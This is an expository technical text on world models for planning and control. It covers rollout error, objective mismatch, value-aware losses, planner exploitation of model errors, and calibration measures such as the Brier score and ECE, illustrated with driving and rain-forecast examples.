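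Missing information can ruin a rollout even when every one-step forecast is the best possible. Suppose a pendulum swings with a period of 20 steps, and a model receives only its current position, not its direction of motion. The best one-step forecast under squared error is then 0.951 times the current position. If the pendulum is released from position 1, it is at −1 after ten steps, but the rollout gives 0.951¹⁰ ≈ 0.61, which is on the wrong side. A model trained directly to predict ten steps ahead would learn to flip the sign and be exactly right. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar et al., 2026) compares the two approaches in linear systems of this sort, including some where the current observation contains everything needed to predict the next step. In those cases, a perfect one-step model would also be perfect at ten steps.

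### Training on the model's own rollouts

The most direct response is to give the model its own predictions as input during training. Terver and colleagues train on the sum of losses L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ, where Lₖ compares the real latent with the model's prediction after k such steps. In simulated environments, planning worked best with two steps and got worse with more. For models trained on real robot video, six steps worked best. They suspect longer rollouts made the simulation models less specialized in the short-context predictions their planner used.

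Rollout training can also reduce accuracy early in a forecast. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) reports little or no gain from it in fluid simulations. For a turbulent flow, the rollout-trained model had 1.5 to 1.7 times the error of the one-step model over the first ten steps. Their errors became comparable only after both forecasts had diverged from the real flow.

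A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for actions that the model predicts will work, including those predicted to work only because the model is wrong. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran the planner's chosen actions in a simulator and trained the model on the results. With a gradient-based planner that replanned as it went, success rose from 68% to 88% in a maze but stayed at 76% for pushing a block and 80% for the wall task. This method needs a simulator, or a robot that can safely make mistakes.

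Their other method needs neither. It slightly shifts the recorded latents and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to still predict the recorded outcome. Success rose to 94% in the maze, 92% for the block and 94% for the wall. This training makes the model smoother, but it also teaches the model that slightly different actions have the same result. That seems harmless in a maze, but it could matter in tasks like gripping, where an error of a millimeter can make the grip fail.

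### Training on the final frame only

Li and colleagues train a model that predicts the final observation in a single pass, without a rollout. The model takes the first observation and a sequence of K actions, and it compresses the actions into one vector. The loss is the squared error on the final observation, and K varies from 1 to 100 during training.

Part of their argument is that a one-step loss weights all steps equally, even though, if L is above 1, an early mistake has more time to grow than a late one and does more damage to the final prediction. A loss on the endpoint accounts for this automatically. The effect of 100 actions is still harder to learn than the effect of one, but the model never has to take its own flawed predictions as input.

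To find out whether the loss or the new design made the difference, they also retrained an existing recurrent model, ADM, on horizons of up to 100 steps instead of its usual three. These are the errors for a simulated walking humanoid:

| Steps ahead | ADM, trained up to 3 steps | ADM, trained up to 100 | Direct model, trained up to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.345 | 0.270 |
| 16 | 0.432 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
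| 100 | 0.776 | 0.300 | 0.266 |

Most of the gain at 100 steps comes from the longer training horizon, since ADM gets most of it without the new design. The longer horizon also makes ADM's one-step error two and a half times as large. Some of the direct model's advantage depends on the task. For a simulated cheetah taking random actions, a one-step model with built-in physics had an error of 0.32 at 200 steps, against 0.51 for the direct model.

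The direct model can produce a whole trajectory by predicting each step separately, but nothing ensures that the predictions are consistent with each other. Li and colleagues worked with deterministic systems and did not test the model in planning. In a stochastic system, squared error on a distant frame would teach the model to predict the mean of the possible frames at that time.

### Rewarding the metric itself

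Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLVR-World* that builders train world models on log loss but judge them by other measures, such as whether a predicted web page is correct or a predicted video looks right. These measures often have no usable gradient, so builders can't train on them directly. RLVR-World uses reinforcement learning instead. A model already trained on log loss generates a group of predictions for the same situation, and a program scores each one against what happened. Training then raises the probability of predictions that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others, with a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. In multi-step video, the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames before the program scores the sequence, so the reward also reflects compounding errors.

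On robot video, a few hundred of these updates reduced a standard measure of perceptual error from 14.8 to 13.4, while another 150,000 updates of ordinary training reduced it only to 14.5. The original model also repeated frames in 48.6% of its predictions, because copying many tokens from the last frame usually keeps log loss low. The new updates reduced that share to 9.9%.

On text games, a small language model's accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 33% to 63%. Much of this gain came from cases where nothing changes, where accuracy rose from 39% to 84%. When the action changed something, accuracy rose only from 24% to 34%, compared with 52% for GPT-4. A web agent that used a model trained this way to choose its clicks completed 14.3% of its tasks, up from 12.1%.

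Each update takes a lot of computation because it requires many full predictions, and the gains usually stop within a few hundred updates. The method also lacks the guarantee that came with log loss. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and it rains on 80% of low-pressure days. A model that generates "rain" 80% of the time on those days is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while one that always generates "rain" is right with probability 0.8, so the reward favors the second model. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model counteracts this.

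One of Wu and colleagues' results is consistent with this. A single prediction from the retrained video model was better than the best of five from the original, but when each model made 100 predictions, the original's best was better. The retrained model suits a planner that can generate only one predicted future per plan, but the original may be better for finding an unlikely future, such as one in which the robot drops the cup.

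## Accuracy that serves decisions

A driver can take a short route or a long one. The short route is worth −100 if it ends in a crash, which has probability 0.1, and 10 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The long route is always worth 3. If a world model predicts a crash probability of only 0.02, the short route's expected value appears to be 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. A driver who relies on that model takes the short route and, on average, does 4 worse per trip than on the long one.

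Log loss hardly registers this mistake. The extra loss from forecasting 0.02 instead of 0.1 is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.02) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.98) ≈ 0.08 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Now take a model that has the right crash probability but renders textures poorly. It predicts frames of 64 × 64 pixels in three colors, and its bell curve for each of the 12,288 values is off-center by a tenth of a standard deviation. That adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats per value, or about 61 nats per frame, more than 700 times the penalty for the wrong crash probability. Yet this model values the short route correctly and picks the long one.

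Even for the crash probability alone, a smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. The short route is better only if the crash probability is below 7/110, or about 0.064. A forecast of 0.06 adds 0.01 nats and leads to the wrong route, while a forecast of 0.5 adds 0.37 nats and leads to the right one.

### Likelihood and reward

Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. A model can improve on its training objective without getting better at the task it is used for. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020).

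Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running cheetah. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to recorded data (high likelihood means low log loss) with the average reward of a planner that used it. On recordings of expert control, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward, but with a lot of scatter. On data that covered the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

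They also deliberately damaged a cartpole model by changing only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the planner's reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can keep its likelihood and become much less useful for planning, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

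There is a theoretical case for training on likelihood, and Wei and colleagues give the bound behind it. Let a policy be a rule for choosing actions, and let its return be its total reward, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. If the policy is the one that collected the data, the model's estimate of its return is wrong by at most

√2 · γ · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward per step and ε is the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real dynamics. A perfect model therefore gives a perfect estimate. But take γ = 0.99 and R = 1, so that no return can exceed 100. To guarantee an error below 1, ε would have to be below about five billionths of a nat. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 1,400, which rules out nothing. A policy that departs from the one in the data adds another term, and departing from it is usually the point of planning.

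As a simple remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to data near an expert's path. This helped when the training set was small, but it requires knowing a good path in advance, which reduces the need for a planner.

### Losses built on value

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the quantities that the planner calculates. Many planners work with a value function v, which estimates the return from each state onward. They improve the estimate by repeated Bellman updates:

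T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where the policy π picks the action in state s, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

where T and T̃ are the updates computed with each model. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get identical results from both. For the driver, a model could predict that the short route always ends in a long delay worth −1. It would be wrong about what happens on the road and still be value equivalent to the truth.

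Value equivalence matters most when a model is too small to get everything right. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size is. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained on likelihood, especially when the models were very limited.

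A value-aware loss turns this idea into a number to minimize:

value-aware loss = (E_model[v(s′)] − E_world[v(s′)])².

The driver's loss is (7.8 + 1)² ≈ 77 for forecasting a crash probability of 0.02 and zero for bad textures. This reverses the ranking by likelihood.

The best-known system with a loss of this family is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. As *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes it, the loss at each time step is

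Σ (policy loss + value loss + reward loss), summed over steps k = 0 to K,

where the model runs K steps ahead on its own latent states, and each term is a log loss. The policy term compares the model's predicted action probabilities with those that a tree search arrived at, the value term compares predicted with estimated returns, and the reward term compares predicted with actual rewards. No term rewards predicting what the screen will look like.

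### When a value loss picks the wrong model

The value-aware loss compares two averages, but a recorded trip has only one outcome. In practice, training compares the value of one outcome sampled from the model with the value of one outcome that occurred. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this substitution can favor the wrong model. For squared error, and apart from a constant that the model can't affect,

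average sampled loss = value-aware loss + variance of v(s′) under the model.

The variance term penalizes a model for predicting that more than one thing might happen. Suppose the model gives a crash on the short route probability p. The value-aware loss is 110² × (0.1 − p)² and the variance is 110² × p(1 − p), so the sum is

12,100 × (0.01 + 0.8p).

This is lowest at p = 0. Training on unlimited data would therefore produce a model that assigns crashes zero probability, so the short route would have a value of 10 and would always be chosen.

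Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated. They call a surrogate loss, one that stands in for another loss, calibrated if whatever minimizes it also minimizes the other loss. This differs from the sense in which probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. A model that predicts with certainty a delay worth −1 gives no probabilities that could match any frequency of crashes, but it would be an acceptable result of training with a calibrated surrogate.

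They correct this by drawing at least two outcomes from the model, estimating the variance from them, and subtracting that estimate from the loss. For the driver, this moves the minimum of the loss back to p = 0.1.

MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which creates a further problem. Suppose the model is perfect and samples a crash, while the recorded trip ended safely. The loss then pulls the value of a crash toward the value of a safe arrival. Averaged over many trips, it pulls both values toward −1, so the value function no longer distinguishes the two outcomes. Subtracting the variance doesn't fix this. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function with a standard method that compares each state with its own successor.

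Neither problem arises if the model is deterministic, as MuZero's is. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can give correct one-step values even in a random world, provided that the states form a connected space and values vary continuously across it. Under those conditions, some state has a value equal to the average, like the delay worth −1.

In tests on small random problems, the correction made no difference when the dynamics were nearly deterministic and helped more as they became more random. On simulated humanoids, it clearly improved a MuZero-style agent with a stochastic model. On simulated dogs, the correction mattered less, but stochastic models beat deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic. This may be because randomness in the model makes its errors harder to exploit.

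### How planners find a model's errors

A forecast of 0.02 harms the driver because it makes a bad route look good. A forecast of 0.3 would be further from the truth but do no harm, because the driver would take the long route anyway. Planners choose plans whose value the model overestimates and pass over those it underestimates, so the errors on chosen plans are not a fair sample of the model's errors.

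The problem grows with the number of plans considered. Suppose 100 routes are each worth 3, and the model's estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the best-looking route will be about 5.5 on average, but the driver will still get 3. With 10,000 routes, it will be about 6.9. Yu and colleagues call the difference the exploitability gap:

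exploitability gap = predicted return of the policy found with the model − its real return.

The gap is 2.5 with 100 routes and 3.9 with 10,000. For the driver with two routes and a crash forecast of 0.02, it is 7.8 − (−1) = 8.8. Better average accuracy does not guarantee a small gap, because a single badly overestimated plan can produce a large one. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about states. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or never visit the many states where a poor model is wrong.

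Their remedy trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's real return. The objective includes the term ln(p/q), where p is the real probability of a transition and q is the model's, so a policy loses reward when it relies on transitions whose probability the model overestimates. Since p is unknown, a classifier trained to tell real transitions from predicted ones estimates the ratio. The lower bound is guaranteed only if that classifier is optimal.

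The best model under this objective is inaccurate by design. It multiplies the real probability of each trajectory by that trajectory's return, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the only two possible trajectories are equally likely and have returns of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Eysenbach and colleagues found that this optimism can help an agent explore, but the model's probabilities would mislead anyone who used them as forecasts.

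### Control that fails while the loss improves

Recent experiments suggest that validation loss can be a poor guide even when choosing between versions of the same model. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models on 872 human-flown episodes of LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. They saved 100 versions of each model during training and had a planner fly 20 episodes with each version. In one run, validation loss kept improving throughout, but the average score, smoothed over neighboring versions, peaked at 153 around the 310th pass through the data and collapsed after the 380th.

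Five of eight runs with the same code and different random seeds collapsed. With another seed fixed, a run collapsed on one type of graphics card and ended at −32, but on another type it did not collapse and ended at 158. Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a warning sign that a builder could compute without flying the lander. They screened 108 statistics, and none passed a test that corrected for the number tried. The most promising had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but the correlation was close to zero on 12 new runs. They also withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper that they had found a working predictor, which was based on a single run.

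All the models checked underestimated crashes in much the same way as the driver's model. A real crash has a reward of −100, but the models predicted only −7 to −10 when they simulated one 25 steps ahead. Healthy runs had this flaw too, so it can't explain the collapse by itself. None of the eight seeds collapsed on Reacher, a simulated arm whose reward depends almost entirely on what the model can currently observe.

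*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a milder case. The version with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 90% of attempts, while the version saved one pass earlier succeeded in 98%. In *Zhengrong* (2026), by contrast, choosing by validation loss worked well on four control tasks. The chosen versions succeeded in 82% to 98% of attempts and never did worse than the final version. But the chosen version was the final one in six of the eight runs, so this was a weak test of the method.

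Sometimes accuracy makes little difference because the model is already good enough. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, flew a simulated drone through 100 scenes with four different models:

| Model | Position error after one second | Scenes completed | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple physics formula | 32.8 cm | 68 | 4.25 s |
| Physics plus learned correction | 8.2 cm | 69 | 2.75 s |
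| Learned only | 6.3 cm | 69 | 3.00 s |
| Physics with true parameters | 2.6 cm | 69 | 3.20 s |

The planner replans 20 times a second, which probably corrects many errors before they matter. Also, only 14 scenes could distinguish the models, because 63 succeeded and 23 failed in all eight configurations. Min and colleagues warn that failing to detect a difference does not show that the models are equivalent. The simple formula was also clearly slower.

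Large prediction errors did matter. When the researchers gave the partly learned model values for the drone's mass and thrust that were each off by 10%, its position error rose to 61 cm and it completed only 8 scenes. With both errors reversed, its position error was larger, at 75 cm, but it completed 17 scenes. Prediction error correctly indicated that the model was badly wrong in both cases, but not which case was worse for flying.

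### A ladder of evidence

Yu and colleagues sort evaluations of world models into eight levels, according to how directly they bear on decisions:

| Level | What the evaluation measures |
| --- | --- |
| L0 | Whether the output looks realistic |
| L1 | Whether predictions match recorded futures |
| L2 | Whether the output fits the instruction and the scene |
| L3 | Whether the output is physically plausible |
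| L4 | Whether a different action produces the right change |
| L5 | Whether predicted rewards and outcomes are accurate |
| L6 | Whether the model ranks policies in the right order |
| L7 | Whether using the model improves decisions |

A model can do well on a higher level and badly on a lower one. The driver's model with poor textures would fail L0 and L1 but still choose the right route. The model with a crash forecast of 0.02 could pass everything up to L3.

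Yu and colleagues applied the ladder to roughly forty works that were likely to make claims about decisions. L1 and L7 were the most common kinds of evidence, and many works reported only those two. Such results are hard to interpret because success at a task also depends on the planner, the reward model and the data. Only about a dozen works tested whether the model ranked policies correctly, and essentially none measured an exploitability gap. Yu and colleagues counted the measures recorded in their own tables and did not audit every appendix, so the exact numbers are less certain than the pattern.

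They recommend that good video quality should never make up for failure at L4 or above. For teams with real robots, where trials are expensive, they suggest a smaller set of tests. These include checking whether the model correctly ranks three to five policies of clearly different strength, and whether the plans it scores highest work when carried out. The second check is cheap and tests for errors where a planner would find them.

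### What a general model is good for

The main argument against fitting a model to one task's values is that tasks change. Suppose the driver gets a sturdier car, which raises the value of a crash to −20. The short route is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so it is the better choice. A model with the right crash probability gives this answer as soon as the driver enters the new value. The model that predicts a delay worth −1 can't, because it has no crash value to update. A driver who uses it keeps taking the long route and again loses 4 per trip.

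Value equivalence becomes more demanding as it covers more tasks. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true model is left. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. With two suitably different policies and k independent value functions, at most 10 × (20 − 2k) remain free, which is 100 for five functions and none for ten. A builder who wants a model to serve every possible task therefore needs an accurate one.

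Even within a single task, the policy changes as the agent learns. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model evaluated policies poorly when they differed from those it had trained on, which limited how much planning could further improve the agent. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favors actions to which its current policy assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

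A value-based loss alone also gives a model little to learn from early in training, when the value estimates are still poor. Many newer systems therefore add latent prediction. Voelcker and colleagues could not get useful performance on their humanoid tasks without it. The two losses can conflict when the environment is random, because latent prediction trains the model toward the average next latent, whose value is generally not the average value. In the driver's case, the model would estimate the value of a state halfway between a crash and a safe arrival.

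Another option is to train prediction and evaluation separately. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model trained only to predict the next observation in text-based household tasks. A separate network, the critic, estimated the chance of success from each predicted state. In a preliminary test, an agent that took the most common of four proposed actions completed 56.9% of its tasks. Choosing the action whose predicted result the critic rated highest raised this to 66.4%, and using real results instead of predicted ones raised it to 70.4%. The predicted results therefore gave most of the improvement that the real results did.

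When Gao and colleagues used these ratings throughout training, the agent's success rate rose from 63.5% to 87.5% on the household tasks and from 39.3% to 52.9% on a harder set of science tasks. The world model almost always predicted the next observation exactly when it followed from what the agent had already seen, but did so only 26% of the time when the action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. In principle, a builder could keep such a model for a new goal and retrain only the critic. The researchers trained both on the same tasks, so they did not test this.

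## Calibration: what it means, what it leaves out and how it is measured

A driver can rely on a model's crash probabilities only if crashes happen about as often as the model predicts. Calibration is this match between probabilities and frequencies. For a yes-or-no event, a model is calibrated if

P(event happens | forecast is p) = p

for every probability p that it gives. A single day can't show whether a forecast of 0.8 was calibrated, because it either rains or stays dry. It takes many days with the same forecast.

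Calibrated forecasts make decisions simple. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. Someone who knows the true probability of rain does best by carrying the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. The same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast.

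The definition also applies to estimates of value. Among plans that a model estimates at 5.5, the average real value should be 5.5. In the earlier example of 100 routes, the model's errors averaged zero, but its estimates were not calibrated, because every route was worth 3, including those it estimated at 5.5. A calibrated model would have estimated every route at 3, so the planner would have had no errors to exploit.

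### More than two outcomes

When there are more than two outcomes, "calibrated" can mean several things. The weakest version requires only that when the model gives its most likely answer a probability of p, that answer is right in a share p of cases. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, complain that researchers don't always realize how weak this requirement is. Suppose a model predicts that a route ends in a safe arrival with probability 0.90, a delay with 0.08 and a crash with 0.02, but the actual frequencies are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The model's top answer is perfectly calibrated, but crashes are four times as common as the model predicts.

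A stricter version checks each outcome's probability separately, which would expose the error in the crash probability. The strictest version requires that, among all cases given the same list of probabilities, every outcome occurs as often as the list predicts, so errors in cases with one list can't cancel errors in cases with another.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) states the strictest version of calibration for outcomes of any kind, which is that whenever the model predicts a distribution Q, the outcomes should follow Q. A world model that predicts camera frames will almost never predict the same distribution twice, so nobody can directly count how often each outcome follows a given prediction. One can check a summary instead, such as whether the cup ends up to the left of its predicted median position half the time. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic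 pool similar predictions and measure how far the outcomes differ from what the model predicted. They intend this measure for ranking models, since a strict test may reject every sufficiently sophisticated model.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and something else at once, and a little algebra separates the two. Group the days by forecast. Let p be the forecast in a group, c the share of days in that group with rain, and b the share of all days with rain. With y = 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, each error has two parts:

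p − y = (p − c) + (c − y).

Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(p − c)(c − y), which averages zero within each group because y averages c there. That leaves

average (p − y)² = average (p − c)² + average c(1 − c).

The shares c average b over all days, so the average of c² is b² plus the average of (c − b)². Substituting gives

Brier score = average (p − c)² − average (c − b)² + b(1 − b).

The term (p − c)² is the calibration error. The term (c − b)² is the refinement, which is large when the forecasts sort the days into groups with very different amounts of rain. The last term is the base uncertainty, and no forecaster can change it. (Some authors use "refinement loss" for the average of c(1 − c), which is better when lower.) For the three rain forecasters, the split looks like this:

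| Forecast, low / high pressure | Calibration error | Refinement | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |

The overconfident forecaster sorts the days as well as the correct one and scores worse only because the probabilities are wrong. Anyone with the records could correct them by replacing 0.99 with 0.8 and 0.01 with 0.2. No such correction can help the forecaster who always says 0.5, because that forecast contains no information from the barometer.

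Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, derive such splits for every proper score. For log loss, the overconfident forecaster's 0.929 is 0.429 − 0.193 + 0.693. They also stress that calibration is relative to what the forecaster can see. A forecast of 0.8 on every low-pressure day is calibrated, though the humidity sensor from the first section would replace it with 0.95 on half of those days and 0.65 on the others. On low-pressure days, the Brier score is then

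0.16 = 0 + 0.0225 + 0.1375,

where 0 is the calibration error, 0.0225 is the cost of not having the sensor, and 0.1375 is the chance that remains with it.

The average of calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two instruments each give calibrated forecasts of 0.8 or 0.2, with errors that are independent given the weather. When both give 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but the odds of rain are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

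### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated if it rains on half the days, even if they take no measurements. Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker example, in which wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

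The constant forecaster has to know how often it rains. In the 1980s, statisticians puzzled over whether a forecaster could be calibrated without knowing even that. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that forecasters whose probabilities all follow from one prior by the rules of probability always expect to be well calibrated. He thought this damaged the theory behind them, because real forecasters can turn out to be badly calibrated, and these forecasters would have assigned that outcome zero probability.

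Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, then proved that no prior guarantees calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of weather. Because a fixed prior and the past record determine the next forecast, an opponent who controls the weather could work it out and make it rain exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5. Every forecast would then miss by at least 0.5. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) applies the same argument to forecasts that become public before someone decides whether to make the event happen.

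*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses probabilities at random can bring them as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of weather. This holds even against an opponent who sees everything except the random draw, a setting described in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022).

A simple version of the method uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each of them, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more wet days have followed it than it predicted. Suppose the tally is +4 for the forecast 0.4 and −2 for the forecast 0.5. The forecaster then says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, so that the forecast with the larger tally is less likely. Rain would push the tally for 0.4 further from zero and bring the tally for 0.5 closer to it, and a dry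 day would do the opposite. If each change counts in proportion to the size of its tally, the expected effects are

- rain: (1/3 × 4 × 0.6) − (2/3 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.13
- dry: −(1/3 × 4 × 0.4) + (2/3 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.13

The weather makes no difference, and the effect is small because the two forecasts are close together. The forecaster can always find a neighboring pair like this, or a forecast whose tally is exactly zero, because the tally for a forecast of 0 can't be negative and the tally for a forecast of 1 can't be positive.

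Foster and Vohra's original forecasting method can become well calibrated using only its own past record, without observing current weather conditions. Good calibration alone is therefore no evidence that a model knows anything about the weather beyond that record. The method is slow, though. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) reports that its average calibration error over T days shrinks like 1/T^(1/3). Apart from a constant factor, that is 0.1 after a thousand days and 0.01 after a million.

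### Multicalibration

One response is to require calibration within many groups of cases. The first section described a model too small to distinguish two cities. It forecast a 0.7 chance of rain on low-pressure days, when the true chance was 0.8 in one city and 0.6 in the other. If both cities have the same number of such days, the forecast is calibrated on their pooled records but too low for the first city and too high for the second.

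Multicalibration would catch this. It requires

P(event happens | forecast is p, case is in group G) = p

for every forecast p and every group G in a large collection. The groups can overlap, such as all days in one city, all days in September and all low-pressure days. The forecaster who always says 0.5 fails as soon as low-pressure days count as a group. If every possible input is its own group, only the true probabilities pass. In practice, the choice of groups depends on how much data and computing power the builders have, since a group with three days in it has no useful frequency.

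Gopalan and Hu explain calibration and multicalibration as forms of indistinguishability. Suppose there are two sets of weather records, one real and one in which a computer draws each day's weather at random using the forecast probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes can't tell the sets apart. If the forecasts are multicalibrated, that person can't tell them apart even when shown which groups each day belongs to. If every forecast gave a 50% chance of rain, someone with barometer readings would soon spot the artificial set, because only half of its low-pressure days would be wet, fewer than in the real records.

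Unlike ordinary calibration, multicalibration over a rich collection of groups also guarantees some accuracy. Gopalan and Hu describe a result showing that the same multicalibrated forecasts do as well as a benchmark set of predictors on a family of loss functions. That would suit a world model whose users may later change how bad they consider a crash to be.

Randomized forecasters can also pass harder tests, including any single statistical test fixed in advance. But in the rain example, a forecaster has to read the barometer to pass a test on low-pressure and high-pressure days, and its forecasts will settle near 0.8 for low pressure and 0.2 for high pressure. By then it has learned how often it rains at each reading. Multicalibration therefore requires knowledge, but only of frequencies in the groups that someone thought to include.

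### Expected calibration error

Few models are perfectly calibrated, so builders need a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it:

1. Sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on.
2. In each bin, find the gap between the average forecast and the share of cases in which the event happened.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts.

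As a formula,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in bin b − share of events in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and n is the total.

Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a set of 123 rain forecasts that a forecaster named Hallenbeck published in 1920. If each forecast sits in the middle of its range, the records look like this:

| Forecast | Days | Wet days predicted | Wet days observed |
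| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–19% | 22 | 3.30 | 4 |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7.75 | 7 |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6.30 | 6 |
| 40–49% | 15 | 6.75 | 8 |
| 50–59% | 13 | 7.15 | 8 |
| 60–69% | 15 | 9.75 | 11 |
| 70–79% | 7 | 5.25 | 6 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 1.80 | 2 |

The differences between the last two columns add up to 6.05 days, so the ECE is 6.05/123, or 0.049. That is a good result, and most of the forecasts were slightly too low.

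The ECE depends on the bins, however. With two bins divided at 50%, some forecasts that were too high cancel others that were too low, and the ECE for the same forecasts and weather drops to 0.032. Very narrow bins raise it. In a bin with a single day, the share of wet days is 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast can appear far off.

The number of bins can also change which model looks better calibrated. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored many saved versions of a small image classifier on 5,000 test images, once with 5 bins and once with 2,000. The relationship between accuracy and calibration error reversed between the two.

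ECE can also jump when the forecasts barely change. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE of 0. Suppose they start saying 0.50001 on low-pressure days and 0.49999 on high-pressure days. If a bin boundary lies at 0.5, the low-pressure days, with rain on 80% of them, now fall into a different bin from the high-pressure days, with rain on 20%, and the ECE rises to 0.3. Gopalan and Hu argue that changing a forecast from 60% to 59.999% shouldn't cause wild swings in a calibration measure.

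### Rewards for hiding what one knows

The most serious fault of ECE is that it can reward a forecaster for withholding information. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true chance of rain is different every day and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster reports the true chance each day. Since no forecast ever repeats, ECE without bins compares each one with a single day's outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The gap is always at least 1/3 and averages about 0.48, which is this forecaster's expected ECE. Another forecaster says 0.5 every day. ECE then compares 0.5 with the fraction of all days that were rainy, which is about half, so over 1,000 days the expected ECE is only about 0.013.

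Using ten equal bins reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. The honest forecaster's expected ECE falls to about 0.025, still roughly twice the other's, because each bin contains fewer days, which makes its frequency noisier. Even a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who says 0.51 every day scores better than the honest one, at about 0.015. Hartline and colleagues prove that on all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never makes the score worse. A builder who chose models by ECE alone could end up with one that gives the same forecast for everything.

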